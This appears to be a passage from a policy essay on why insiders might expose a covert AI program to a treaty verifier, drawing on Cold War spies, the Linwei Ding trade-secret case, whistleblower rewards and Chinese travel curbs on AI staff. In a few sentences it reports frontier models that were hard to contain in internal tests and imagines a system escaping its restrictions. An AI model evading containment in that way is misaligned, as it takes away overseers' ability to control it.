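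Ames later told the journalist Pete Earley that he had wanted the money less for "what it could buy" than for "what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure. Ames, serving a life sentence, had reason to prefer this explanation to greed, and he plainly enjoyed spending. He may also have feared that one of the agents he named would expose him. Still, a wish to prove his worth would help explain why he carried on after the debt was gone.

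Terry Thompson, the CIA psychologist, drew a similar conclusion from interviews with convicted spies. To some, being without money meant being without status or power. Others had a pressing bill and could not wait or plan a legal way to pay it. The psychiatrist David Charney talked to Regan and two other spies who had wanted money, and concluded that an intolerable sense of failure lay behind their desire for it. But he was working from only three people, and he met them after they had been caught, which may have added to their sense of failure.

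A verifier would need to treat these two kinds of insider differently. Someone with an urgent debt needs a modest sum quickly and might stop cooperating once the debt is paid. Someone who wants proof of his worth, as Tolkachev seems to have wanted when he asked for "six zeroes", may care more about how the sum compares with what others received.

### What spies earned

Of the 172 Americans whose payment Herbig knows, only 18 received $100,000 or more. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, John Walker, Clyde Conrad and Ames each received at least $1 million. All four began spying before 1990 and died in custody. Of the 66 people who began since 1990 and whose sentences are known, 63 went to prison, although 28 of them received less than five years.

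These figures leave out spies who were never caught, who may have done better. They also come from an illegal market in which sellers can't enforce a price and often deal with undercover agents. A verifier could publish its terms and build a reputation for keeping them. So the poor returns from spying don't show that a reliable reward would fail, though they suggest that many people who sell secrets judge the odds badly.

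### A Google engineer and his startup

The best-documented case of an AI insider motivated by money and career is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who worked on Google's AI data centers in California. He joined Google in 2019 and began talking to a recruiter in China the next year. According to The Wire China, the recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little success. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and that month he began copying confidential Google documents to a personal account. Rongshu then offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

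That is $168,000 a year, probably no more than Google was paying him, so the title and the prospect of owning part of a company may have attracted him more than the salary. In 2023 he left Rongshu to start his own company. While still on Google's payroll, he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of the size he proposed. Someone who had heard about the presentation alerted Google. When FBI agents asked Ding about his notes, he said he had taken them "only for my career".

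In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge let the theft convictions stand, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s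 company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, but his ambitions involved both a competing business and the Chinese state. He applied to a government talent program and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. Collins and colleagues examined 29 cases in which insiders stole company secrets for a foreign beneficiary. Nearly all the thieves wanted to help a competitor or start a business, and more than 70 percent were scientists or engineers. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, an Australian employee of an American defense contractor, stole eight techniques for breaking into software. He sold them to a broker whose customers include the Russian government, and the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) imposed sanctions on the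 broker as a result.

An engineer in a covert AI program who wanted money would have the same choice of buyers. A rival company or state might pay a great deal for the program's code, while a verifier needs only to learn that the program exists and where it is. Selling to another treaty member's intelligence service would also reveal the program to that state, but it might prefer to keep quiet and use the technology. A verifier should therefore pay for evidence of a violation and never for the technology. This fits the limits Baker and colleagues would put on what an insider may hand over.

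### What a reward adds for different staff

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes typical pay for occupations similar to those a covert program would need. The table shows how many years of that pay a $1 million reward would replace.

| Insider | Nearest occupation | Median yearly pay, May 2024 | Years of pay in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Computer and information research scientist | $140,910 | 7 |
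| Data-center technician | Electrician | $62,350 | 16 |
| Supplier's clerk | Bookkeeping, accounting or auditing clerk | $49,210 | 20 |

The figure for researchers is much too low for the people at the top of the field. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received large offers. A researcher of that standing would be unlikely to risk prison for $1 million. A reward would matter to her mainly as insurance, because exposing the program could end a very well-paid career.

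For the technician, $1 million could pay off a mortgage and cover retirement, so a reward might make him consider informing when he otherwise never would. But he would have to hear about the offer and understand that the building he maintains is illegal. The clerk is perhaps the easiest to reach. She may already hold invoices that prove an unusual purchase, and she can copy them without understanding AI. But she sees only a small part of the program, so the verifier might have to pay several such people for fragments that mean little on their own.

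American wages are a poor guide to what a reward would mean elsewhere. China's statistics bureau put average pay in urban workplaces outside the private sector at about 124,000 yuan in 2024, or roughly $17,000, which makes $1 million nearly 60 years' pay. That much money would be a much stronger inducement to a Chinese technician than to an American one, and the Chinese government would be much more likely to see it as a bribe.

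### Who would pay, and how much

Scher proposes the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, as a direct model. The SEC gives successful whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects from the offender. According to Bullock and Arnold's *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people by mid-2025. That averages about $5 million each, but one award in 2023 was almost $279 million, so a typical recipient got far less.

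Some evidence suggests that financial rewards bring whistleblowers forward. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers could often claim a share of what the government recovered, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. In a survey experiment with about 2,000 American employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards mattered less to people who thought the misconduct morally offensive, and could even discourage them from reporting it. If this held for AI, a reward would do more to recruit a clerk with no strong moral objection than a researcher horrified by the project.

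American legislators have so far focused on protecting whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would forbid companies from punishing employees who report serious dangers to US officials or within the company. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, describe no reward in it. The bill would not protect an American who reported a secret government project to a foreign verifier.

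The SEC's percentage also depends on having an offender the agency can fine. When a state is the violator, nobody collects a fine. Other states may impose trade sanctions, but sanctions raise no money for rewards, and they cost the states that impose them. If the verifier fined a company that ran the program for the state, the state's own courts would have to enforce the fine. Member states would therefore have to put up the money beforehand and decide what a report is worth. A fixed sum would not tempt an employee to wait while a fraud grows, as a percentage can, and the verifier could offer more for early reports.

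Governments have paid fixed rewards to defectors. In 2017 South Korea raised its maximum reward for North Korean defectors with important information to 1 billion won, then about $860,000. During the Korean War the United States offered $100,000 to the first pilot to deliver a Soviet-built MiG-15 fighter. No Kum-sok, a North Korean lieutenant, landed one near Seoul in September 1953 and received the money, but he said he had not heard of the offer when he defected. A verifier could easily overestimate the effect of rewards by counting every one it pays as proof that they work.

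To leave an insider no worse off, a fixed reward would have to replace his lost income and cover the cost of getting his family out, housing them, and probably protecting them for years. At the salary Rongshu offered Ding, 25 years of lost pay come to $4.2 million. An SEC whistleblower can usually stay at home and may remain anonymous, so the SEC's awards are closer to pure gain. Relatives who stay behind are harder to compensate, because a government that wants to punish them can do things no payment makes up for.

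Scher and colleagues left payment out of the whistleblower article of their draft treaty, fearing that other states would see it as buying defectors. Describing the money as compensation for losses might soften the objection, particularly if the fund paid citizens of every member state on the same terms. An American who exposed an American program would then receive as much as a Chinese engineer who exposed a Chinese one. This would probably not satisfy a government that had just lost an engineer, but it might matter more during the negotiations, when each side is judging whether the other wants a verification scheme or a cheap way to recruit spies.

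### Curveball

Rewards can also attract false tips. The SEC received more than 18,000 tips and paid 68 people in its 2023 fiscal year, so it needs a large staff to sort the tips. A verifier would probably get fewer, but each false one could lead one state to accuse another.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball, produced one of the most damaging false reports of recent decades. He reached Germany in 1999, applied for asylum, and told the German foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he had helped build germ laboratories on trucks near Baghdad and that an accident there had killed 12 people. The BND sent reports of the interviews to Washington but largely kept the Americans away from him. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account. Within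 days, UN inspectors visited the site and found a wall blocking the route that the trucks supposedly took. American analysts had seen the wall in satellite pictures and had assumed it was temporary. The CIA did not conclude that Janabi had made the story up until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

People still disagree about Janabi's motives. Many officials thought he wanted asylum and a comfortable life in Germany, and the BND supported him for years, partly through a salary from a front company. He told the Guardian in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein, and denied that he had done it for asylum. He is a poor witness, and he could have wanted both. If his account is true, a verifier that paid nothing would still attract some people who invent violations to harm a government they hate.

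A program can guard against invented reports by paying only after someone has confirmed them. The SEC already does this, since its awards come out of penalties it has collected. The method would suit a hidden data center well, because inspectors can check the location the insider gives. Confirmation could still be slow. Scher suggests modeling inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal. No member has used this power. If a state turned inspectors away from a suspected AI site, the verifier would have to decide whether the refusal counted as confirmation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation.

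An insider who has fled needs somewhere to live before any inspector has visited the site, so safety and living costs have to come first and the larger sum later. Janabi, however, got safety and living costs before anyone had checked his story. A verifier could withdraw them from anyone whose report failed, but that would frighten off honest people who were unsure they could prove what they knew. A researcher on a secret project that ran on a single server might be telling the truth and still have nothing for inspectors to find, so a reward that depended on confirmation would be worth very little to her.

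## Ideology, loyalty to another country and conscience

A researcher who would turn down a reward might still expose a covert AI program because of her beliefs. PERSEREC's coders would probably record her motive as divided loyalties, which Herbig describes as allegiance to more than one country or cause. But she may have only one allegiance and think what her government is doing is wrong.

Sims (2015), in *Unauthorized Disclosure*, used an even broader category, the disgruntled employee, which combined ideology, disillusionment and loyalty. She reviewed 11 Americans who had disclosed secrets, including Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and Edward Snowden, who gave journalists documents about American surveillance, and found that ten of the 11 fitted this type. The category may help managers notice unhappy staff, but it is less useful to a verifier because Montes and Snowden wanted different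 things and gave secrets to different people.

### What the insider wants to happen

Someone who believes in a rival political system wants it to survive or win, and goes to the state or party that represents it. At his sentencing, Walter Kendall Myers told the court that he and his wife had wanted to help Cubans "defend their revolution". An insider like him has little reason to limit what he hands over, since anything useful to the rival serves his purpose.

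An insider can be attached to another country for reasons other than its politics. He wants that country to be safe or strong and goes to its officials, often convinced that his own country will lose nothing. Ben-Ami Kadish, the Army engineer who let an Israeli official photograph documents in his basement, grew up in British Palestine and had fought for Israel's independence. He told the judge he had believed he was helping Israel "without harming the United States".

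An insider who thinks his own program is wrong or dangerous wants somebody to stop it, change it or at least know about it. He goes to whoever seems able to make that happen, and doesn't have to prefer the recipient's political system or feel any tie to its people. Vanunu went to a newspaper, Chang to the CIA, and Pasechnik to the British government. The rise in divided loyalties among American spies since 1990 is therefore weak evidence about how common this motive is.

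People mix these motives. Montes said at her sentencing that she had felt "morally obligated" to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. Her objection to her own government's conduct suggests conscience, but she responded by trying to strengthen the other side. Such cases are easier to tell apart by what the insider wanted to happen than by whether the insider had moral reasons, because nearly every insider claims to have had them.

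### Hall and Fuchs

Theodore Hall was 19 when he decided to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb. He was a physicist at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project laboratory that designed it. The best evidence of what he thought at the time is in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1*, a translation of notes that Alexander Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took from KGB files.

In October 1944 Hall went to New York on leave, hoping to speak to an official Soviet representative, though he didn't know any. He tried a company that distributed Soviet films, and its director sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, who wrote about the war for a Russian-language newspaper and also worked for Soviet intelligence. The two talked about politics for almost an hour while Hall grew more and more nervous. When he started biting his nails, Kurnakov showed him an article about flying bombs and asked whether that was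 what worried him. Hall said it was "much worse than that".

Kurnakov asked Hall why he thought he should reveal American secrets for the sake of the Soviet Union. Hall replied that it was the only country that could be trusted with something as terrible as the bomb. Since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he said, the Soviet Union ought to know about it and keep up with the experiments. Otherwise other powers could blackmail the Soviet Union at the peace conference, and he believed the fate of his generation depended on that country.

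This argument combines faith in a rival system with fear of what any country might do with a monopoly. Hall's faith had limits even then. He had belonged to the Young Communist League, but he told Kurnakov that he couldn't stand its leaders' narrow-mindedness. He also worried that people would have nothing left to strive for once communism had made life good for everyone. In a written statement in the 1990s, he no longer mentioned trusting the Soviet Union. He said he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly" if a depression followed the war, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*. Gusterson (2023) adds that Hall had heard reports that General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, had called the Soviet Union the weapon's real target.

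Both accounts may be slanted. Kurnakov was writing for superiors who would welcome a politically sound recruit, and by the 1990s Hall had good reason to leave out his trust in a state that had since collapsed. Fear of a monopoly appears in both, so it is the safest part to accept.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses* reproduces part of his 1950 statement. He said he had at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on the bomb was going on, but they wanted more details and he agreed to supply them. He initially passed on mainly his own research, but at Los Alamos he gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he considered the worst thing he had done.

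He did not spy for money. In February 1945 he refused $1,000, saying that the Soviets needed it more. Time's *Return of the Traitor* puts his total payment at $280. The article also reports that he believed he was helping to bring about peace, and that he kept his communist and democratic loyalties "in two separate compartments".

Fuchs said that his views changed after the war, when he worked at Harwell, the British atomic research center. Most of the English people he had known before joining the project were on the left. At Harwell he met others whose decency impressed him, and he began to hold information back. He had reason to present himself as reformed, since he hoped to keep his job, and after his release from prison he told KGB officers that bourgeois ideology had misled him. Still, he stopped spying in early 1949, about a year before he confessed, which fits a real change of mind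 but also a fear that investigators were getting close.

Fuchs first planned to say only that a secret program existed, which is roughly what a verifier would want to hear. He ended up handing over a bomb design because the people he told wanted to build a bomb. A verifier barred from accepting models or code, as Baker and colleagues propose, would have less reason to press an insider for more.

### Helping a rival build the weapon

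Haynes and Klehr (2017), in *Venona*, conclude that spying gave the Soviet Union the bomb several years sooner and at much lower cost, and that it emboldened Stalin's diplomacy. Gusterson estimates that it saved about two years. Soviet physicists would have built the bomb without help, but spying meant that two countries had it during that time instead of one. Hall spied so that a Soviet bomb would balance the American one, and he did not try to stop either.

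Hall later defended the result by suggesting that without a Soviet bomb, the United States might have used one on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. Some historians argue instead that Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he now had the bomb. Neither claim can be tested. But even if Hall was right about deterrence, his reasoning gave him no point at which to stop passing secrets, because each new American weapon would create a new imbalance. After the war he passed the Soviets information about the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum.

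A member of a covert AI program could reason as Hall did and send the model to a rival so that no single government controls superintelligence. This might reduce the danger of one government dominating others, but if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, a second copy makes things worse, because deterrence only works when the people who own a weapon can decide whether to use it. Insiders may say they are frightened of AI because they fear their government or because they fear the system itself, but a verifier can count only on those who fear the system to want the work stopped.

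Others at Los Alamos shared some of Hall's worries but did not pass on secrets. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, recalled hearing Groves say at a dinner in 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat left at the end of that year, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and kept the project's secrets. A young physicist who shared a room with Hall complained that the work was being kept secret from the Soviet Union, and said he would tell Soviet representatives about it if he had the chance. When Hall hinted that he had already taken steps to do so, the roommate took back what he had said and moved out within two weeks. This story reached the KGB through Hall and a friend, so the details may be wrong. Hall predicted that the roommate would not inform on him, and apparently he was right.

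### Kuklinski's warning

Colonel Ryszard Kuklinski, a senior officer on the Polish general staff, spent about ten years passing secrets of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, to the CIA. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *The Spy Who Really Came In From the Cold* describes his motive as patriotic fear. He knew that the alliance's officially defensive plans were for an offensive in Europe with about two million soldiers. He concluded that NATO could respond to an attack of that size only with nuclear weapons, and that they would fall on Poland instead of Moscow.

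Like Hall, Kuklinski helped the other side because he wanted to prevent a disaster. But he revealed his own side's war plans, which NATO could use to prepare for an attack, and so perhaps discourage one, but not to build the thing he feared. The plans would also have helped NATO win a war, so Kuklinski had to trust that NATO wouldn't start one.

If PERSEREC's coders had covered foreigners, they might have listed divided loyalties as a motive for Kuklinski too. He thought he was loyal to Poland and that its government was serving Moscow. A Polish military court sentenced him to death in his absence in 1984, and after the fall of communism Poles argued for years over whether he was a patriot or a traitor. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1997. An insider who exposes a covert AI program could expect a similar argument at home, and it might not be settled in their lifetime.

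Kuklinski was also sometimes wrong. According to History Ireland's *Soviet invasion?*, he warned on December 4, 1980, that 15 Soviet divisions, with Czechoslovak and East German support, would invade Poland on December 8. Warsaw Pact leaders met in Moscow on December 5, and the invasion never came. His American handlers considered him cool and reliable, and unlike Curveball, who invented his story, he seems to have reported honestly what he could see from his post. A verifier that punished every mistaken report would lose informants like him.

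His escape shows that a person with strong convictions may still need a way out for his family. When Polish counterintelligence seemed likely to identify him in 1981, the CIA prepared an evacuation plan that did not include his family, according to *Duty not treason*, published by Poland's Institute of National Remembrance. His wife and sons ultimately left with him.

### Going to the public

American leakers are the clearest examples of insiders who objected to something but did not go to a foreign intelligence service. Herbig's 2017 study covers seven people charged over leaks. Five gave information to a journalist, a blogger or WikiLeaks, one to a pair of lobbyists, and one to a lawyer at a civil rights organization.

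Shamai Leibowitz, a lawyer with American and Israeli citizenship, translated Hebrew for the FBI in 2009. That April he gave a friend, the blogger Richard Silverstein, about 200 pages of secret transcripts from wiretaps of the Israeli embassy in Washington. Leibowitz thought Israel's efforts to influence Congress and American opinion went too far, and he feared that Israel would attack Iran's nuclear sites and drag the United States into a crisis. Silverstein used some of the material on his blog and burned the transcripts when he realized that the FBI was investigating. Leibowitz pleaded guilty and received a 20-month sentence. He told the judge that he had let his "idealism and misguided patriotism" get ahead of him.

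Leibowitz leaked material that could embarrass Israel, although a security officer who looked only at his second passport might have worried that he would help it. He wanted Americans to know what he knew because he hoped this would make an attack less likely.

Herbig finds that five of the seven leakers strongly objected to something they had seen at work. Three of these five, including Leibowitz, also enjoyed being treated as experts, as did the two leakers who had not objected. The two objectors who did not enjoy that role were Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, and Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer.

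We can't conclude from these seven leakers that people who act on conscience avoid foreign governments, because Herbig defines a leak partly by who receives it. An American with the same objection who gave secrets to a foreign embassy would count as a classic spy, as Montes does. Samuel Morison, who sent two secret photographs to a British military magazine in 1984, is in the database as a spy because the recipients were not Americans. The seven cases do show that some insiders with a moral or political objection will accept a serious risk of prison to inform their fellow citizens.

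People who leak secrets for reasons of conscience may end up dependent on a rival country without intending to. Snowden, whom Herbig discusses but does not count among her cases, said his only aim was to inform the public. The United States revoked his passport while he was trying to find asylum, and he settled in Russia, where his presence was useful propaganda for the government.

Five of the insiders described so far said that they feared a war, and they wanted very different things done about it.

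| Insider | War he feared | What he wanted | Whom he told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | American attack on the Soviet Union | A Soviet bomb | Soviet intelligence |
| Chang | Chinese attack on Taiwan | An end to Taiwan's bomb program | CIA |
| Kuklinski | Nuclear war in Poland | NATO to know the Soviet plans | CIA |
| Leibowitz | Israeli attack on Iran | Americans to know about Israel's lobbying | A blogger |
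| Lawrence Franklin, Pentagon analyst | War between Israel and Iran | A different American policy on Iran | Pro-Israel lobbyists |

### Fear among AI staff

Some staff at the leading AI companies already have the fear that Scher and colleagues hope will move insiders to speak. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too.

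In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop.

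The people who want training to stop largely agree with the treaty's drafters. The report is also evidence that some insiders are willing to talk, since Axios probably learned about the unreleased models from people who worked with them. However, "many" could be a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees have more reason than others to speak to a reporter.

The consequences of this dissent were real but limited. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. None of these critics risked a treason charge for resigning or giving an opinion, and they could look for other work in the same field.

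Most of them also kept their employers' technical secrets. In an open letter in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to raise concerns with the public, but accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets. Like Rotblat, they left or warned in general terms. A general warning would not help a verifier, who would need to know that a hidden program exists and where to look. A government might also refuse to let staff leave a covert program, or watch them closely after they leave, as Russia did with Alibek.

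Fear does not always make people leave, either. The Center for AI Safety also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk. People who work on AI safety can reasonably think they do more good inside a company than outside it. Someone in a covert program could reason the same way, and she might be right if the program would go ahead without her.

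### Who would join a covert program

The fear that Scher and colleagues count on can also be a reason to join a covert program. Many physicists went to work on the atomic bomb because they were afraid Germany would build one first. An AI researcher could think that superintelligence might kill everyone and also that her own country, being more careful than its rival, should build it first. She would find this much easier to believe if she thought, as Alibek did for more than 15 years, that the rival was cheating. Her fear of AI and her loyalty to her country would then both be reasons to keep quiet.

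A covert program would also attract people who are not afraid of the work. Suppose that a fifth of a country's AI researchers think the forbidden work is intolerably dangerous, and that they are one-fifth as likely as the others to join. They would then make up about 5 percent of the program's researchers, or five people in a team of 100 instead of 20. Vetting could reduce this share further, and so could the departure of worried staff from the companies where a government would recruit. In October 2026 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged such departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice may be good for other reasons, but following it would leave fewer people with this motive in teams that a state might later take over.

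Selection has limits, though. The Manhattan Project employed Hall, a former member of the Young Communist League, and Fuchs, a communist refugee, partly because it needed physicists of their ability. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) describes an internal history from 1944 which claimed that the project's counterintelligence agents had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out, although they had not detected either man's spying. A government that hurries to build a covert AI program might make similar compromises to get the best researchers, but it would need fewer of them if AI systems did much of the research.

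People may also change their minds after they join, and Fuchs's account suggests that this partly depends on whom they meet. If living among people outside his political circle weakened his commitment to the Soviet cause, a program that keeps its staff together on a closed site might prevent a similar change. Staff who had read and argued about the dangers of AI before they joined would be harder to isolate from outside views than the Soviet biologists, many of whom had never heard an outsider's view of their work. A researcher who joined because she thought the system would be controllable might also reconsider after watching it escape its restrictions in a test.

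### What a treaty would add

Hall began from the claim that nobody could take the bomb away from the countries building it. If he had believed that an international body could, his fear of a monopoly would have given him a reason to inform that body and less reason to help the Soviet Union catch up. A treaty with a credible verifier would give insiders that option. It would probably not persuade committed supporters of the rival state, who want that state to win. But for people who fear domination by one government, a verifier able to stop the program would be a better answer than a second program.

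A treaty also sets out a rule that the insider's own government has accepted. Matthew Diaz's case illustrates why this might matter. In 2004, shortly before Diaz began a six-month posting at the Guantanamo Bay detention center, the US Supreme Court ruled that the detainees there could challenge their detention in American courts. Lawyers asked for the detainees' names so they could represent them, but the Pentagon refused. Diaz thought the refusal was illegal. He printed the names of 551 detainees from a classified network, shrank the pages to the size of index cards, hid them in a valentine and mailed them to a lawyer who was suing for the list.

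Diaz thought the Supreme Court had already settled the matter, so he did not have to decide for himself that secrecy was wrong in general. An engineer who exposes a covert AI program could likewise say that she is upholding her country's promise. She would find that much easier to tell herself or her family than that she had taken the other side.

But Diaz had no one to send the list to who had the authority to accept it. The lawyer who received it, unsure whether she could legally have it, handed it to the court. The judge informed the FBI, which traced the package to Diaz, and a court-martial sentenced him to six months in prison. At his sentencing he admitted that he could have objected in other ways and said he was ashamed of having acted anonymously. A treaty could name a body entitled to receive such reports and obliged to protect the people who make them. An insider's government could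 still call her report espionage, but she would have a legal argument that it was not.

The Soviet Union had also agreed to a ban on biological weapons, but the ban created no body to check compliance, so Soviet biologists could not learn from a neutral source that the Americans were complying.

The choice of verifier would matter most to insiders who still feel loyal to their country. For an American engineer, telling Chinese officials about an American program could feel like doing what Hall did, even if she only wanted to stop the program. Reporting to an international body with staff from many countries would be easier to justify, if the body did not pass technical details to China. The body would also need to be well known. When Kurnakov asked Hall, half joking, why he wasn't afraid of betrayal, Hall answered that almost half a million people read Kurnakov's articles, and added, "If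 you can't be trusted, no one can."

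## Coercion, personal attachment, grievance and recognition

Theodore Hall went to the Soviets because of what he thought the bomb would do to the world. Other insiders have had more personal reasons, such as a threat to a relative, a lover who wanted the documents or a quarrel with a manager. Coercion, attachment, grievance and the wish for recognition all depend on a person's private situation, so a treaty can't easily influence them with a published reward or an appeal to principle. The employer, which in a covert AI program is also hiding the violation, knows far better than a verifier which of its staff have an elderly mother at home or have just missed a promotion.

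### How blackmail worked and why it faded

In 1954 John Vassall, a clerk in the office of the British naval attaché in Moscow, went to a party that the KGB had arranged. Agents photographed him there having sex with men, which was a crime in Britain as well as in the Soviet Union. Soviet officers later threatened him with the pictures, and he began passing them documents. He continued for years after returning to London, until the police arrested him in 1962. The KGB also paid him, and he spent the money on good clothes and an expensive flat. The threat seems to have started his spying, and the money made it easier to continue.

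The KGB's photographs were a threat because British law and British employers punished homosexuality. The United States government likewise refused security clearances to gay people for decades, so an American whom a foreign service threatened to expose stood to lose his career whether he gave in or confessed. In 1995, President Bill Clinton ended refusals based solely on sexual orientation.

The other common threat was against relatives. An emigrant from Eastern Europe might have a good job in the West while his mother still lived in their home country. A communist security service could hint that her pension or freedom depended on his cooperation, and he had no way to get her out.

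Herbig's explanation for the decline of coercion, that both threats lost their force, is plausible, but her figures suggest that the decline came earlier. Five people in the earlier group had coercion as a main motive, and nobody who began spying in the 1980s did, though the Iron Curtain stood for almost the whole decade. Its fall could at most explain why coercion did not return.

Coercion also requires a recruiter, and the many people who volunteered to spy in the 1980s did not need to be recruited. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, and the database does not record people who were threatened and went straight to the FBI.

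### Threats that keep staff quiet

The government behind a covert AI program would have much more leverage over its staff than any foreign intelligence service. It controls the courts, the passports and often the jobs of staff members' relatives, so officials would seldom need to state a threat.

China's recent treatment of its leading AI staff suggests how this control could work, although China has signed no AI treaty it could be breaking and says it wants to stop technology from leaking abroad. In 2025 officials began by warning leading researchers and executives to avoid the United States, fearing that they would reveal technical secrets or that the Americans would detain them as a bargaining chip, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Staff at the AI company DeepSeek began handing in their passports soon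 after its R1 model became famous, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

By May 2026, China had moved from advising some AI workers about foreign travel to restricting it. Some people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Some private-sector engineers had previously only had to report their trips, according to heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. The authorities had also kept the chief executive and chief researcher of the AI startup Manus from leaving the country while reviewing its sale to Meta.

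In September China extended the limits to families. Spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking must now get permission even for short trips abroad, and officials plan to add more people to the list, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The measure is not a complete ban, and 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that it is unclear whether it covers the relatives of everyone under restriction.

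A new Chinese border regulation gives the government a firmer legal basis for stopping citizens from leaving. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026), officials can stop a citizen who has broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime overseas that endangers national security can lose the right to travel for six months to three years after coming home. China's internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers.

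The regulation is public, but most information about how individuals are treated comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg, so nobody outside the government can say how many families are affected.

If Taiwan had had a similar rule in 1988, Chang Hsien-yi would have needed permission for his family's holiday in Japan, and the request could have drawn attention to the whole family just before he fled. 吳 reports speculation by outsiders that the Chinese authorities want to prevent this kind of escape.

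The reported limits apply mainly to founders, executives and leading researchers. A technician who maintains cooling pumps at a secret data center might still be free to take his family abroad, so a verifier could find it easiest to protect the people who know least. The limits may also change who becomes an insider. Bloomberg, as cited by InternetUA, suggests that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. If many left, the researchers available for a secret program would be those with weaker ties abroad.

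An American program would rely on different threats. Americans with security clearances generally need approval for private foreign travel, but their relatives do not. The government could revoke an insider's passport, as it did Snowden's, and prosecute him under the espionage laws. It could not easily punish his parents or stop his children from leaving. Fear for other people would therefore probably keep more insiders silent in a closed state than in the United States, where insiders would mainly fear prison.

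### Asylum for a whole family

Scher suggests that guaranteed asylum should extend to a whistleblower's family. This addresses the right fear, but asylum mostly helps people who have already got out. The insider's family has to leave before him or with him, so they need a believable reason, and perhaps permission, to travel. He also has to decide whether to tell them. Chang's wife learned the truth only in Tokyo, when it was too late to refuse.

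A foreign government can do little for someone who is still in their own country, as Chen Guangcheng's case shows. In April 2012 Chen, a blind lawyer, escaped from house arrest and reached the American embassy in Beijing. The embassy could shelter him but could not fly him out without China's consent. After weeks of negotiation, Chinese officials let him, his wife and their two children go to New York. A court later sentenced his nephew to more than three years in prison for injuring officials who burst into the family home after Chen's escape. Chen had mainly embarrassed local officials over forced abortions. China would presumably be much less willing to release an engineer who had revealed a secret AI project.

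The nephew's sentence also raises the question of whom a guarantee should cover. A verifier might bring out an insider's spouse and children, but is unlikely to bring out parents, siblings and their families. An insider who is close to his nephew may decide a guarantee for his children is not enough.

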